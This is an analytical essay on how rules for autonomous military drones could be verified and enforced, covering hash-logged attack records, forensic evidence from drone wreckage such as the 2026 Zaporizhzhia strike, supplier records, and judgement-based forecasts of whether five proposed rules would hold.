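Arms inspectors usually measure something physical. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this method in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and say that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. A drone that needs an operator's approval and one that does not may have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in a software setting.

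Inspectors could in principle read a weapon's software, but armies would resist because this could expose the weapon's weaknesses. A state could also install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) concludes that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own.

A ban on a visible feature would be easier to check. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever their software, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, not just nuclear-armed ones. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote, and he does not expect them to give the drones up soon.

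*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military factories as feasible within two to four years and lists secrecy and a lack of political will as the likely obstacles. Those inspectors would look for powerful new weapons, which are easier to find than a setting on a drone. States may also not use their inspection rights. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has taken place.

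### Records that show who was in control

In 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed checking attacks afterwards instead. Whenever a remotely operated drone attacked, the control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the people responsible. The drone would separately record what it did and when. The army would keep both recordings.

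A program would then compute a hash of each recording, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording and that nobody can use to reconstruct it. An international body would collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the recordings no longer had military value, it would select some attacks, ask for the original recordings and compute the codes again. If the codes matched, the army had not edited the recordings in the meantime. The control station would also send its code to the drone by radio, and finding that code on the drone would show that the two had been in contact.

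The international body could select attacks at random, so it could examine one even if the victims had no way to complain. The method may also work better in the hills than in Ukraine. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that jamming in Ukraine routinely cuts the operator's link, so a missing code there would often have an innocent explanation. An army fighting a group without jammers could not blame jamming for a missing code.

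The scheme still has gaps. A drone that blows itself up cannot keep its own copy, so both codes would be stored at the control station, which belongs to the side under investigation. An army could also leave an attack out of the records. Inspectors would notice only if they heard about it from someone else, such as a villager, and found no matching code. Altmann says that researchers still need to study systematically how armies could cheat.

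A complete record also doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* points out that when engineers design a drone swarm, they settle at what point a person makes a decision, if at all. The record might show that an officer pressed a button and forty drones then divided the targets among themselves.

Cryptographers can also prove that a particular AI model produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 test in which one such proof took more than 13 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone's vision model could be much smaller, and the proof could wait until after the attack. But the proof would not show whether a person could have stopped the drone.

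### Evidence from wreckage

Investigators without access to the attacker's records can still study the drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, describes several signs to look for. The table lists these signs with other possible explanations for each.

| Sign | What it suggests | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | Strong evidence of autonomy | The drone flew to fixed coordinates |
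| An AI chip | Weak evidence of autonomy | The chip helped the drone follow a target that a person had chosen |
| No AI chip | Strong evidence against autonomy | – |
| Reactions much faster than a person's | Autonomy | – |
| Hundreds of drones attacking together | Too many for individual pilots | The drones followed programmed routes |

A recent case shows how much investigators can learn with such methods. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drones, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found a small computer inside, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They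 said the code also showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognise and attack.

This is much stronger evidence than the UN experts had in Libya, because it includes the software. But it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia could encrypt the computers in future drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds to examine. In the hills, residents could photograph a drone without an antenna, but they would probably need foreign experts to read its code.

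Russia could also dispute whether the weapon was autonomous. Investigators believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, for instance a propane tank. The 2026 elements exclude cases where a person decides the specific target and the timing, and Russia could argue that the operator had chosen the petrol station as the target. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might not cover the attack if the drone was looking for propane tanks.

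### What suppliers know

Investigators can trace a drone's parts but learn little from them about how an army used the drone. Nvidia describes its Jetson Orin as a low-cost computer for civilian robots and machine vision, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026). Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Sales records might show where the computer left the legal trade, but not who programmed it to attack.

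Software companies may know more about how a system is used. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* describes tools from American suppliers that monitor a system as it runs and produce data auditors can follow. If an army buys such software abroad, the supplier's government could ask for these records before approving the next delivery. An army that writes its own software has no outside company keeping such records.

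### Forecasts for five rules

The forecasts below are judgements, not calculations from data. Each is the chance that a state that has accepted a rule will keep it through a year of war with an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind, assuming the state has the technology to break it. A state keeps a rule if its leaders and commanders neither order nor tolerate regular violations. A gap of ten percentage points between two forecasts means little.

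| Rule | Military gain from breaking it | Visible to outsiders | Who else could punish | Who could break it | Clarity | Chance it holds (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launch | None | Hardly | Allies and nuclear rivals | A few leaders and engineers | Clear for the launch, less so for the advice behind it | 95% |
| Human approval of each attack | Moderate | Sometimes | Allies, suppliers and voters | Commanders and drone crews | Clear except for swarms and lost links | 50% |
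| No autonomous weapons that target people | High | Sometimes | Allies, suppliers and voters | Governments and units that can change software | Fairly clear | 40% |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Moderate | Rarely | Few, since violations look technical | Planners and drone crews | Depends on the numbers | 30% |
| Minimum review of AI-proposed targets | Moderate | Almost never | Mainly the state's own legislature and courts | Any officer who approves targets | Clear for time, unclear for quality | 25% |

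The forecasts assume that drafters write definite limits, but current drafts are vaguer. In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). That phrase, like similar wording in Britain's policy, is too vague for anyone to tell whether a rule using it had held.

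**Nuclear launch.** Scharre and Lamberth think an adversary probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command, so outsiders would have trouble enforcing this rule. But the rule would hardly need enforcing. Automatic launch is attractive mainly because it is fast when enemy missiles are on their way, and the group in the hills has no missiles. A false alarm could also destroy the state that relied on the system. A government that broke the rule would probably do so out of fear of another nuclear power. The 95 percent is therefore evidence only that a rule can hold without retaliation when there is little to gain from breaking it.

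A more likely problem is that AI influences the decision without making it. Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI sorts information for commanders. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on information sorted by AI to understand what was happening.

**Human approval.** A rule requiring human approval is more likely to hold than the record on gas suggests, because an army gains less from autonomy when the enemy is weak. Altmann considers faster reactions the strongest military motive for autonomy, but says that human reaction times do not matter in strongly asymmetric situations. A group without jammers also cannot cut the links between operators and their weapons. Autonomy would mainly let the state use fewer crews, which matters more in a long war or if it wants to fly hundreds of drones at once.

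**Weapons that target people.** A ban on autonomous weapons that target people may be no easier to keep than a rule that a person must approve every attack, even though any state that follows that rule also obeys the ban. If the ban were its only commitment, a state could buy autonomous drones, train its crews to use them against trucks, and later load software that recognises people. The ban also hampers an army more against fighters on foot than against an enemy with tanks, so the temptation to break it is strongest in wars like the one in the hills.

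**Limits on area, duration and target type.** These limits resemble the failed restrictions on submarines and bombers because both allow the weapon in some circumstances. If commanders may release drones for one hour over ten square kilometres, they can extend that to two hours when the fighters leave the area, and each extension will look minor. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that commanders match a drone's autonomy, for a set time, to its certified abilities and the risk grade of the area. Armies have their own reasons for such limits, which could protect their troops as well as civilians, but commanders would care less about the limits where they had no troops on the ground.

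**Review of proposed targets.** A minimum review would not take much staff time. Spending ten minutes instead of 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list would have taken Israeli officers about 6,200 hours, or roughly a month for a team of 39. The forecast is low because outsiders could not tell whether officers had spent the time, and because the rule depends on many people who may be under pressure to approve targets quickly.

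A longer review may also fail to catch outdated data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab. By Iran's official count, the strike killed 168 people, including over 110 children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that points to old data in the Maven system, which still classified the site as a military compound. If that is right, an officer could have studied the record for an hour without finding the mistake. Requiring officers to confirm a building's current use from a recent, separate source would do more to prevent such mistakes than requiring a minimum review time.

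### One rule in four wars

The 50 percent for human approval is an average over very different wars. The figures here are judgements too.

A democracy that has ratified the rule and is fighting the group in the hills might follow the rule about 65 percent of the time. Its operators can approve attacks from a safe distance, so compliance does not put them in danger. Members of the mine ban mostly seem to have kept it when fighting armed groups that laid mines themselves. The main risk is that a long war leaves the army short of crews. The chance of compliance might be closer to 75 percent if the democracy buys its drones from other treaty members, and closer to 50 percent if it makes its own.

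For an autocracy fighting the same group, the chance is perhaps 35 percent even if it has ratified. Morrow found that ratification made practically no difference to non-democracies unless the enemy had ratified too, which an armed group cannot do. Officers and journalists who expose violations would also face greater risks. An autocracy that depends on a foreign supplier might be more likely to comply, but only if the supplier cares how its customer uses the drones.

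If a strong state that has joined the treaty attacks a weak state that has not, a chance of about 45 percent that the rule holds seems reasonable. The weak state may have laboratories to examine wreckage and diplomats to publicise the results, as Ukraine does, but it may also have jammers, which make autonomous drones more useful to the attacker. The treaty's wording also matters, because a rule that applied only between members would give the attacker a legal excuse.

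If the armed group has cheap autonomous drones, the chance that it follows a rule requiring human approval is perhaps 20 percent. If the opposing army jams the group's radio links, autonomy might be the only way for the drones to reach a target. A group that wants foreign recognition might still hold back, perhaps through a pledge like those that Geneva Call collects. Once a group uses the drones, the state also has an excuse to stop complying, and the chance that the democracy complies might fall from 65 to 50 percent.

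### Could cheap drones restore the threat of retaliation?

One objection to these forecasts is that the imbalance may not last. Computers like the one in Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars each, so many armed groups could afford a thousand of them. Kallenborn writes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that choose their own targets. A rule that looks unenforceable today might therefore work through reciprocity in a few years.

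The drones' low price removes one obstacle to retaliation, the lack of a weapon. But the drones also have to do enough damage to leave the state worse off than if both sides had complied with the rule. Regular attacks on barracks or airfields might do that, but hitting a few unmanned vehicles would not.

The group must also be willing to hold its drones back for as long as the state does, because the state has nothing to gain from restraint if the group will use its drones anyway. The group would need enough control over its fighters to keep the bargain, since the state might mistake one commander's unauthorised attack for a change of policy.

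A disciplined group that holds territory, has long-range drones and wants recognition might meet all these conditions. Its threat to retaliate could then help enforce a rule that outside pressure alone was too weak to enforce. But Russia and Ukraine can retaliate against each other, and both have still made their drones more autonomous. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister as saying that Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Cheap drones seem more likely to weaken an AI weapons rule in the hills than to strengthen it, because they give both sides a reason to use autonomy before they give either a reason to stop.

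### Would software records make the rules easier to enforce?

Another objection is that AI rules could be easier to enforce than older ones. Armies already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, whereas a rifle shot leaves no record of who ordered it. Altmann estimates that adding hash codes to such records would cost almost nothing compared with developing the weapons.

If records were compulsory, outsiders would also no longer need to prove that no person had approved a strike, because a strike without a valid record would itself be a violation. That would make it harder for a government to blame a malfunction or a disobedient crew.

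Better evidence helps only if someone acts on it. In the game-theory example, where the state gains 2 a month by violating the rule, a penalty of 4 was too weak when outsiders detected only 30 percent of violations. If records raise detection to 60 percent, the expected penalty rises to 2.4 and the state complies. But if the penalty is only 1.5, the state breaks the rule even when detection is certain. Records would therefore improve compliance most among states that depend on foreign weapons or aid. If a supplier insisted on records, the chance that such a state keeps requiring human approval might rise from 50 to about 65 percent. Records would change little for a great power that makes its own weapons.

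States also have to agree to hand the records over, and recent history is discouraging. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

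Wan and colleagues think verification requires both sides to trust each other while they are highly vulnerable. A strong state is not very vulnerable to an armed group, so it would be unlikely to accept inspections for the group's sake. It might accept them because it fears another strong state's drones, and the group could then benefit from records designed for wars between states. That would depend on the treaty's scope, because governments could agree to keep records in wars between states but exempt their campaigns against rebels, as the CCW's 2001 amendment would allow.
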